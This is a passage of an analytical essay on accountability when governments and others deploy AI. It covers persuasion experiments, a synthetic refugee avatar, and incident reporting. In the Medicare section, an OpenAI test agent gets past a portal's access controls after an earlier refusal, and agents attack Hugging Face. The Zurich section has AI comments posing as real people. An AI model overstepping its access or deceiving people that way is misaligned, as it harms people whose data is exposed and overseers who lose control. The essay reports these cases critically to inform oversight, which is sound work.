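Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that the usual answer to such worries, putting an official at the end of the process, is inadequate. He describes an "oversight fallacy", in which a government makes someone responsible for checking results after the important choices have already been built into the system's goals, data and performance measures.

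He imagines a city that lets one platform coordinate traffic, energy, policing and budgets, and later lets it set its own intermediate objectives. Investment moves towards neighbourhoods that perform well. Police patrols increase where officers have recorded more incidents, so officers record even more there. Each decision fits the goals the city chose, so a reviewer who checks decisions one at a time may find nothing to reject.

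Santoro wants governments to decide before deployment what a system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act without a person, and what level of poor performance triggers a review or shutdown. He also separates administrative errors, such as bad calibration, from political ones, such as failing to decide how much fairness to give up for efficiency. More careful review can fix the first kind, but only someone with political authority can fix the second.

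The UAE has adopted part of this approach. Its red line and its mapping of services limit agents in advance. Al Olama also compared agents' permissions to banks' "maker and checker" systems, in which one person prepares a transaction and another approves it. But Santoro also wants political leaders to authorise the trade-offs and be ready to defend them. The UAE government has published only two percentages, which gives residents little to question.

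But he is too dismissive of late review. An official who looked at the cook's case could find the filing under the hotel's old name in a few minutes and save his job. She couldn't change the deadline that made the agent close cases so quickly, or see that it treated Urdu letters differently. The government needs to set limits at the start to address those problems, and also have a person review cases like the cook's at the end.

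### When claimants run their own agents

Mira will take instructions from residents, but it will belong to the government. One official said such an assistant succeeds if it achieves what the customer wants. That standard works well when both sides want the same thing, such as a renewed passport. But if the government has refused a permit, it has little reason to give the applicant an assistant that will keep challenging the refusal.

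People can now run agents of their own. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, describes asking the AI agent OpenClaw whether his home was in a fair band for council tax, a British property tax. It replied that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and suggested next steps. Loosemore stopped it there, but he believes that with one click it would have compared floor areas and old sale prices, written an appeal and submitted it, at a total cost of about 12p.

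Here the affected person chose the goal, judged the result and could stop the agent at any time. He would also suffer the consequences if it made up a fact, such as a nonexistent bedroom in his neighbour's house, but he would have chosen to take that risk.

Loosemore argues that many public services depend on slow and confusing procedures to discourage people who are entitled to help. Agents can fill in forms without tiring, which becomes a problem for these services when everybody uses one. Loosemore cites a dashboard by Chris Schmitz, a doctoral student in Berlin who calls the result "agentic flooding". Appeals over British benefits have risen by more than 60% since the first AI tools for benefits appeared in 2022.

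That figure can't show the effect of agents, which Loosemore says arrived only at the end of 2025. The increase may have other causes, such as more claims or harsher decisions.

In Australian aged care, for example, about one assessment in 100 led to a request for review, or some 800 in total. If AI agents raised that to ten in 100, the department would have 8,000 requests, and everyone would wait longer unless it hired more reviewers. People without an agent would be worse off, because they would be in the same queue with weaker applications. The increase would come from more of the people who thought their assessment was wrong asking for a review, not from assessments becoming less accurate.

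Loosemore warns against making procedures harder to keep agents out, because that would start an arms race between governments and their citizens. He thinks governments will have to clarify or tighten their rules and lose some useful grey areas. The UAE could also let a resident's agent obtain the log entries for that resident's case. The cook's agent could then see that the search had missed the hotel's old name and send the right document, without taking up an official's time.

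## AI that persuades in the name of a cause or a community

Loosemore's agent would have argued his own case with his permission. An AI system can also argue on behalf of people who never asked it to, and try to persuade people who don't know they are talking to a machine.

Suppose a campaign for rent control has an agent message voters about a tenant who lost her home after software closed her claim. The voters and the tenant are both affected, so each of the three questions applies to both. The campaign chose the goal of collecting signatures and evaluates the result by counting them, and neither the voters nor the tenant had a say in that goal. A voter knows whether the argument convinced her, but not whether it was true, and the tenant may never see the message. If the agent made up part of the story, the voter has signed a petition on false grounds, and the next tenant with a true story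 will have a harder time convincing people.

Human campaigners can do all of this too, but an AI system can hold far more conversations at once. In recent experiments, a conversation with an AI also changed people's minds more than a conversation with a human did.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On Reddit's r/changemyview forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone who changes their mind gives the commenter a mark called a delta. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted comments written by language models on the forum without telling its users. According to Synopsis, a University of Lausanne site, they posted nearly 1,800 comments in more than 1,000 discussions.

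Accounts posting AI-generated comments in an experiment on Reddit posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit* reports that a separate program scanned users' profiles to help personalise the arguments. The researchers said they had reviewed every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful, though they evidently didn't consider a false claim to be a rape victim harmful. Because of this review, the system had less freedom than most AI agents.

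The invented identities wronged two groups. Users gave weight to experiences that nobody had had. Real survivors had fictional ones speaking as members of their group, including a man who played down his trauma. They could not disown him because they didn't know he was invented.

Particle.news' *University of Zurich Halts AI Study After Reddit Experiment Sparks Legal Action* reports that 1,783 comments earned 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. Without a comparison with human commenters on the same posts, that figure can't show whether the AI was unusually persuasive. A delta also records only what a user said that day, so it doesn't show what the user believed a month later. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that Reddit's spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts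 from other users, so some of the comments may have reached nobody.

### Who could have stopped it

The university's ethics committee advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The researchers did neither. The committee's assessments are only recommendations, so it could not forbid the project. The university said the researchers themselves were responsible for carrying it out.

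Nobody asked the forum's moderators before the Zurich study began. They could have refused, and probably would have, because the forum bans AI-generated comments. They are not hostile to research, and say they have helped more than a dozen teams. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone.

The researchers apologised for breaking that rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Their argument has some merit, since people who know about an experiment may behave differently, and anyone planning a covert campaign will not ask for consent either. But the researchers decided on their own that the users should bear the burden of producing this knowledge. The bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators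 rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that taking part in a study is a service to researchers, so people must hear about even low risks.

After more than a month of exchanges with the researchers, the moderators told the forum about the project on 26 April 2025. They also complained to the university and asked it to apologise publicly and block publication. The university replied that the project had produced important insights, that the risks were minimal, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate and outside its remit. It gave the principal investigator a formal warning.

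The public reaction was much harsher. Within days, the researchers decided "of their own accord" not to publish (Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Reddit's top lawyer said the company was considering legal action (404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The university would not name the researchers, but it promised stricter reviews and said its committee would coordinate with online communities before such experiments.

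Of the four remedies that Cranefield and Oren list, this provides a mild sanction and a promise not to repeat the conduct, but no redress or compensation. The researchers chose the heaviest consequence themselves, which was not to publish. That also means the public doesn't get the full findings that the researchers deceived people to obtain. The forum may have lost more than the researchers did. Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

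The university could have prevented this by making the moderators' written permission a condition of approval. Moderators are unpaid and unelected, so they are imperfect representatives, but they were the only people who both knew the community and could keep the researchers out. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also call the experiment unethical, while defending the need for transparent experiments.

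### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how much researchers can learn from people who have agreed to take part. The preprint, first released in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded the work.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation, usually about 14 minutes long, with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. Participants knew they were in a study but not whether their partner was human. The AI system pursued a goal over several messages and chose its own arguments,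 so it was a simple agent, although it could only write.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

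The debaters competed under favourable conditions. Four were world champions, and as a group they chose the policy positions, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. The gap narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1, on a slightly different calculation from the table's, which compares humans and AI within each experiment.

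The AI systems seem to have won mainly by writing more. They replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Across the human and AI groups, those who made more claims persuaded more, whether or not the claims were accurate. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Recipients therefore can't be relied on to check the message, even though they are the only people outside the campaign who are certain to read it.

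Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. So a single conversation is unlikely to change many people's views permanently, though nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would.

### What a donation measures

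In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, 1,528 of them talked to Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 talked to one of 18 professional canvassers, and 341 had a conversation about something else. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The researchers instructed the model to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

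People who had talked to the AI gave an average of 21.3p more than the control group, equivalent to an extra £213 per 1,000 conversations. People who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more than the control group, equivalent to an extra £66.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. At the top of that range, the AI's average would be less than twice theirs. The difference between the two effects is more certain, at between 11p and 18p.

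The result is weaker evidence about ordinary fundraising. AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, an average of about £36 each, while participants in the study were giving away part of a £1 windfall. The canvassers also had to type. At £140 an hour, a ten-minute conversation cost about £23. About four and a half months later, participants got another £1 and the same choice, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave this time.

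A donation is a proxy measure, as 30 seconds of listening was for SAHELI. It measures a message's effect on the donor, but not whether the charity spent the money well, whether the donor gave less to another charity that week, or how the message portrayed the people it was about. The canvassing firm helped the researchers, but the paper describes no role for the families the charity helps.

If a message about a hungry girl whom nobody else can save raises 30p, and one about how her mother and neighbours reopened the village school raises 20p, an agent rewarded for donations would learn to send the first. The mother might find that message humiliating, or she might put up with it for the extra 10p, but the donation figures can't show which.

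### A refugee assembled from reports

In May 2025, the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research put two talking avatars online. "Ask Amina" plays a woman who has fled Sudan for the Metche refugee camp in Chad. "Ask Abdalla" plays a commander in the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that many of the refugees fled. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) suggests that aid workers could question Amina when a real survey is too slow or dangerous, and that negotiators could practise on Abdalla. It also suggests that Amina could be used to persuade, by helping to "quickly make a case to donors" about which population needs help first.

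The avatars ran on OpenAI's language models and drew their answers from surveys, aid reports, folklore, local news and social media posts. Albrecht says an "anthropologist agent" gathered and organised this material by itself. Madad, who attended the launch workshop and builds similar tools, disputes this in *Ask Amina* (2025) and says the avatars had no goals, planning or memory. However the material was gathered, the avatars themselves were chatbots rather than AI agents.

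To test Amina, Albrecht asked it 20 questions based on four documents about refugees that weren't in its collection. He marked an answer correct if it matched the most common one. Amina got 16 right, which he reports as 80% accuracy.

That figure is much less impressive than it looks. Twelve of the questions were yes-or-no questions, and the right answer to ten of them was yes. A program that always said yes would have got ten right, while Amina got eight. Amina got the other eight questions right, but one repeated an earlier question about whether most of the refugees were women and children, and on another it named three of the four options. For seven of the 20 questions, the correct answer came from surveys published in 2021, about two years before the war that Amina had supposedly fled. Albrecht acknowledges that the sample was small, that the avatar may answer the same question differently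 each time, and that the language model may already have seen the surveys in training.

Amina, the avatar, said it wasn't sure whether its children had received the measles vaccine and that opportunities to get it were limited, but according to the survey 96.4% of people had received it. Such a mistake could lead a donor who trusted the avatar to pay for vaccines when families needed food. In answer to two other questions, Amina claimed more schooling for itself and its children than most of the refugees had.

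Even with a perfect score, the avatar Amina's answers would leave out many respondents. In one survey, 58% had borrowed money, so the correct answer for Amina is that she has borrowed money. That answer omits the other 42%, whom the survey's results include.

Albrecht didn't test Abdalla against the behaviour of real commanders. In the sample negotiation, Abdalla calls a monitoring scheme with no military presence "a pragmatic approach" soon after insisting on military escorts. It also praises Amina's remarks about safe spaces for women, although Human Rights Watch has accused the RSF of crimes against humanity. Albrecht sees "surprising points of agreement" in this conversation, but they more likely reflect chatbots' tendency to be agreeable. A negotiator who had practised on Abdalla could be badly unprepared for a real commander.

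### Who appointed Amina?

Many people at the workshop objected to the whole idea. Grainne O'Hara, a former director of international protection at the UN's refugee agency, asked why anyone would build a synthetic refugee when real refugees can speak for themselves. Daniel Naujoks of Columbia University said letting one voice stand in for millions was "misrepresentation". Another participant asked whether aid organisations that consult an avatar based on their own reports are only talking to themselves.

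Albrecht's best reply is that, during an epidemic or in a war zone, the alternative to the avatar may be no survey at all. Ordinary surveys have faults too, since interpreters are often untrained and refugees may tell aid workers whatever seems likely to bring help. But Amina's answers are based partly on those same surveys, so they have the same faults. And when an emergency keeps researchers out, they can't collect new information for the avatar, so its answers are hardest to check when aid workers need them most.

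Even if a human spokeswoman for the camp were also unelected and wrong about what most people want, other refugees could argue with her or choose someone else, and she would live with the consequences if the food ran out. Amina has nothing at stake, and the refugees can't dismiss it. It may be useful for searching reports, but an aid worker would then be better off with plain answers that give the percentages and the date of each survey. The face and the first-person stories add no evidence and make it easy to forget that no refugee said any of it.

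Albrecht largely agrees about authority. He recommends that refugee-led organisations from Darfur review and approve Amina and have real power over its design and use. In a later post, *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (2025), he says this power should include the right to reject how an avatar portrays them. Pittsburgh's food pantries never had that much power over the algorithm they helped design.

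But Amina was already public, and the paper reports no such approval. The workshop's web page, UNU's *AI agents in humanitarian action*, lists speakers from the UN, the US Army War College and Meta, but none from a refugee-led organisation. Liselott Hitz, who worked on the avatars, called them a demonstration meant to raise these questions, not a product. The demonstration did raise them, but mostly among professionals.

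Some aid organisations see chatbots as a form of accountability in themselves. In *Nonhuman humanitarianism*, Madianou criticises chatbots that supporters present as an efficient way to improve accountability to affected communities. A chatbot can answer a refugee's questions about a late food delivery, but it gives her only information unless someone is required to act on her complaint.

### Labels, consent and approval

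The three projects protected the two groups of affected people to very different degrees.

| Safeguard | Zurich experiment | Donation experiment | Amina |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audience knew it was talking to AI | No | No | Yes |
| The audience agreed to take part | No | Yes | Yes |
| The people represented approved the message | No | None reported | Recommended, none reported |
| Outsiders can check the results | Barely | Partly | Partly |

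Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, but it may not make people much harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. If that holds for conversations, an honest campaign has little reason to hide its use of AI. A label would have exposed the false identities in Zurich, where a language model posed as a rape survivor, but it would not help a reader identify which of 37 claims are false.

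Consent protects the audience from becoming part of an experiment without knowing it. People can also consent to some uncertainty, as those in the donation experiment did when they agreed to talk to a partner who might or might not be human. Outside a study, a voter could agree to receive messages and keep the option to stop them. The voter's consent does not protect the tenant in the story, who needs a say of her own.

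Outsiders can check only part of the donation experiment. The researchers registered their plans in advance and published the data needed to reproduce their results, but they released only 24 sample conversations. The institute's policy forbids sharing the rest because they often contain personal details and could help someone train a more persuasive model. These are good reasons, but without the conversations, a charity or a family can't check what the AI said about them. An independent auditor with confidential access could check this.

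Such safeguards are worthwhile because persuasion can do good. Cheap, capable advocacy could help a tenants' group compete with a landlords' lobby, and voters could learn more from a chatbot with good information than from an ordinary campaign leaflet. Another team found that conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Science*, which published the paper, has since flagged it over problems with its methods, although the researchers' reanalysis reportedly supports the findings (Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

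Hackenburg and colleagues add that the gains may go to whoever can afford the best systems, or to developers, who can decide which positions their models will argue for. A tenants' group that relies on a commercial model would then share control of its message with a company its members have no power over.

Approval by the people represented is the hardest safeguard to put into practice, because an agent writes something new in every conversation. If the replies in the donation experiment were as long as those in the earlier experiments, the AI wrote more than two million words, which would take one person about 150 hours to read.

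The tenants in the rent-control campaign could instead approve a list of facts and stories the agent may use and a list of things it must never say. They could read a random 5% of the conversations, which would take about a day for a campaign of that size. They could also have the power to halt the messages if they found that the agent had invented an eviction. The campaign should pay them for that day, as it would pay a canvasser.

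## An AI agent in an Australian government health portal: who was told, and when

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing got past the access controls of an Australian government health portal, and nobody in Australia noticed. OpenAI discovered the breach in August, told the government on 10 September and answered questions about it at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October.

The agent was not working for Services Australia, which runs the portal and the Medicare health insurance scheme, or for anyone who relies on Medicare, so the incident can't show how well agents ration care or process claims. It matters because the people exposed had no relationship with the developer. A tenant whose claim an agent wrongly closes can at least complain to the city that bought the agent, but a Medicare patient in Perth had no contract with OpenAI, no account to cancel and, until late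 September, no way of knowing about the incident.

### From a refused request to a breach

OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which publishes health statistics. It then found a way into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI dates the breach to 18 June, while the Australian timeline puts it between 4 and 5 am on 19 June. These dates can both be right, because it was still 18 June in California.

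The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that clear obstacles had blocked the agent and that it had found a way round them (bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, relaying Reuters). OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend. Nobody at the company chose the portal or told the agent to break in, so the case resembles Matthias's responsibility gap. But OpenAI chose to let an agent with fewer safeguards use the live internet, and it could have started monitoring its models in real time before June. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that the company now does this during tests and that an alarm sounds if the models use the internet in unintended ways (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

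### Ninety-two days

Most of what the public knows about the delay comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. The news reached the prime minister's office about 92 days after the breach, counting from the Australian date of the breach.

| Stage | Days | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
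| Breach (19 June) to OpenAI's internal record of it (12 August) | 54 | OpenAI, by watching its agents, or Services Australia, by watching its portal |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email (10 September) | 29 | OpenAI |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 9 | Services Australia, by passing the email on sooner, or OpenAI, by also telling ministers |

OpenAI found the breach while searching billions of past agent runs. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, one day earlier than the documents do. The company waited a month, then emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 am on a Thursday. Staff opened it the following afternoon, during a daily check, and confirmed the weakness the next Tuesday.

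Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports two reasons Kwon gave for how OpenAI handled the notice. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and that its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell. He accepted that neither reason was good enough. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company formally told the government, which is hard to reconcile with the second reason. It is not clear whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

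Services Australia was slow too, although nine days is much less than 83. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly discovered weakness, and now take about ten hours. If he is right, checking the inbox once a day is too slow. In 2024 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) had already found that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents were only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The ANAO reported that the agency agreed to ten recommendations.

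### Who judged the harm

OpenAI held the best evidence, which was the record of what its agent had done. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. That email also contained the first assessment of the harm. OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of some internal files and created a small test file on the server, and that a review had found no evidence of access to patients' records, personal information or credentials.

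Ministers took a similar view. Marles said the portal held aggregate statistics and no personal medical records or bank details. In November Albanese called the incident minor in terms of privacy but still serious, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report.

"Minor" is probably a fair description of the privacy harm, but the public has to take it on trust. Aggregate figures can sometimes identify a person, such as the only patient in a remote town to have a rare treatment, and an independent assessor would check for that. Accounts also conflict about credentials. Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự* lists authentication information among what the agent retrieved. The article is third-hand and may be wrong, but a published investigation would settle the matter.

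On 24 September, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) released the *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review that it would lead. The review was to consider reporting duties, penalties and how agencies share information. Services Australia took part, although its own handling of the email was under review. In November the government published and accepted all 18 recommendations, including that companies should report sooner. It did not publish the findings, so patients cannot read how the reviewers divided the blame for the delay.

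### An apology and a hearing

OpenAI apologised publicly on 29 September and agreed to send Kwon to the parliamentary committee on AI (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026). Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

The hearing had most of what Bovens requires of a forum, but it lacked a consequence. The company explained itself, politicians asked why it had waited, and the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police told the inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. This reason is odd because the government was the victim and could have made the report itself. Bot Mutiny, again citing the Guardian,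 says OpenAI will face no criminal penalties. Whether anyone could claim compensation is a separate question of liability.

Public pressure seems to have had some effect. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours and notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It also said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day searching old records for more incidents. These efforts are substantial but voluntary, and outsiders know about them mostly from OpenAI.

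### The Hugging Face investigation

Outsiders learned much more about another break-in by OpenAI's agents. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI and another outside group, Redwood Research, published reports on the same day.

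METR had enough access to count more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by about 1,200 agents, estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack, and offer an explanation of why. Nobody outside government has examined the Australian breach in that detail. METR is also separate from the company whose agents caused the harm and the company that suffered it, whereas Services Australia helped review an incident in its own systems. METR published its findings, so other researchers can dispute them.

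This is a good model, but its one large weakness is that METR has no legal power to demand records, so it depended on the cooperation of the company it was investigating. A company can cooperate over one incident and stay silent about another. When the Hugging Face reports came out, OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for two weeks, and it waited another two weeks before emailing Services Australia. The most likely reason for the difference is that Hugging Face had noticed the attack and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

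Australia's parliamentary committee wants outside access to depend less on companies' goodwill. In October it advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). Its final report proposes giving these evaluators "employee-like access" to a company's systems, according to *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman. An evaluator with that access might have seen the internal record on 12 August, but would still have needed a duty, or at least a right, to tell Services Australia without the company's permission.

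### What a useful record contains

A failure record is useful if people who run other systems can recognise the same fault in their own and tell whether anyone has fixed it. It should describe the harm, who noticed it, how long that took and what is still unknown. It doesn't need the technical details of a break-in, which would mainly help someone trying to repeat it. The record below is for the Medicare portal.

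| What to record | The Medicare portal |
|---|---|
| System and task | An unreleased OpenAI agent with reduced safeguards, researching medical spending |
| What went wrong | After failing to get data from one agency, the agent got past the controls on another agency's portal and read non-public files |
| People exposed | Australians who use Medicare, none of whom had chosen to deal with the agent |
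| Harm, and who assessed it | OpenAI found no evidence of access to personal records, and ministers agreed. No independent assessment is public |
| How it came to light | OpenAI searched its old records after the Hugging Face attack |
| Who holds the evidence | OpenAI has the record of the agent's actions, and Services Australia has whatever its server logged |
| Repairs | OpenAI says it added real-time monitoring and alarms. Services Australia began securing the portal in September |
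| Consequences | A public apology and a parliamentary hearing, with no penalty |
| Still unknown | Whether the agent retrieved credentials, why the portal's operators noticed nothing, and what the government's review found |

An official at a pensions agency who read this would know to ask whether her staff would notice such an agent, and who reads the security inbox at weekends. But compiling the table requires drawing on a parliamentary hearing, a senator's request for documents and press reports in several languages. A busy official won't do that for every incident, so someone has to be responsible for writing the record.

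The same headings would work for an error inside a public service. The record for the tenant in the first section would show that the agent relied on an old payroll entry, that she discovered the mistake when the letter came, and that the city had not checked how many other claims it had closed for the same reason.

### Who has to report, and what

In Australia, companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, partly makes up for this. Anyone can submit a case and editors check it, but the editors rely mostly on news reports. They could not have listed the Medicare breach before the press knew about it, and a benefits agent that quietly underpays people may never appear there.

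Some governments have made reporting compulsory. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many that decide on public benefits. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to companies that develop the most capable models.

| Scheme | Who reports | What | How fast | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
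| AI Incident Database | Anyone who wants to | Harm or near-harm involving AI | No deadline | The public, after editors check it |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | At most 15 days after learning of it, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | The market regulator in the country where it happened |
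| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, plus some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | A state office that oversees AI developers |

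None of these laws would clearly have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, even if it had happened within their jurisdiction. The agent was an internal research model, not a high-risk system on the European market. In California, losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a catastrophic risk means harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

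Article 73 would do more for people who depend on public services. If an AI benefits agent rejected claims written in Urdu more often than others, that could breach anti-discrimination law, and the provider would have to report it. But the 15-day reporting period would not begin until somebody noticed the pattern. The EU has also postponed its main duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. None of these three reporting rules requires the company to tell the people affected, although data protection law sometimes does.

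Australia plans a broader reporting duty. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to say immediately when their models go rogue. The review's recommendation is only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, but on the same day the government promised a law requiring rapid notification, enforced by a new regulator. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is still no draft law, start date or threshold for which companies it covers.

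The definition of an incident will matter more than the deadline. The recommendation mentions "misaligned behaviour", which would cover the Medicare breach even if it hurt no one. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the proposed laws would have applied in June. Even a 72-hour deadline would have shortened the 92 days only to 66, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Requiring developers to monitor agents while they run would shorten that time the most, and Australia's planned rules on security controls could do this.

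### Systems that disappear quietly

When a government drops a system that didn't work, the public may never hear about it, whereas a break-in makes news. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 automated systems that governments in Australia, New Zealand, North America and Europe had paused or cancelled. Common reasons included agencies' own doubts about whether the systems worked, criticism from campaigners, press investigations and court cases.

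Their research shows that governments do cancel these systems, which is useful to know if a supplier describes automation as inevitable. It can't show how often governments do so, or why most cancellations happen, because the researchers could find only the ones that left a public trace. They would probably have missed a system that a few officials abandoned after a bad pilot. Even well-documented projects can end without an explanation, as SAHELI did in India.

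Researchers leave out failures for similar reasons. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, followed 221 survey experiments that a single programme had accepted and run. Those with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those that found nothing, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Journals were only part of the problem, because many researchers never wrote a paper to submit. These were social science experiments, not tests of AI, but someone whose agent failed to help tenants faces the same choice between writing up the failure and starting something more promising.

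A public agency has further reasons to say nothing about a failure. The minister who announced the system may still be in office, the supplier may not want to be named, and the staff who understood the failure may have changed jobs. Amsterdam was unusually open about Smart Check, even though its openness gave critics material to use against the city.

Funders could change this fairly cheaply. They could require teams to register every trial publicly before it starts, so that missing results would be visible, and withhold the last payment until the team publishes a short account of what happened. A two-page note explaining that caseworkers ignored an agent's advice would save the next city more money than another successful demonstration.

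### Punishment, security and the aviation model

Security is one respectable reason for a company to say little after an incident, because a public account of how the agent got in could help someone else get into a similar portal before its owners fix it. This justifies withholding the technical details for a few weeks, but not the 29 days before OpenAI's email, because telling Services Australia privately would have let the agency start repairs sooner without helping attackers.

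The other reason is legal exposure, because a company that reports an incident gives the regulator evidence against itself. That risk would increase if Australia created an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model's harmful conduct, which its review suggests exploring. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to matter. He may be right about fines, but an executive who could go to prison over an internal record has a strong reason not to order the search that would produce it.

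The parliamentary committee suggests a compromise in which regulators could not use the information in a company's compulsory report to penalise it, but could still investigate independently and penalise it based on what they found. This would work well when the victim has good evidence of its own. In the Medicare case, Services Australia might never have noticed the breach, so the protection could amount to immunity unless the regulator could separately demand the agent's records.

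Aviation addresses this problem with confidential reporting. Since 1976, American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. Without that promise, few pilots would report lining up with the wrong runway.

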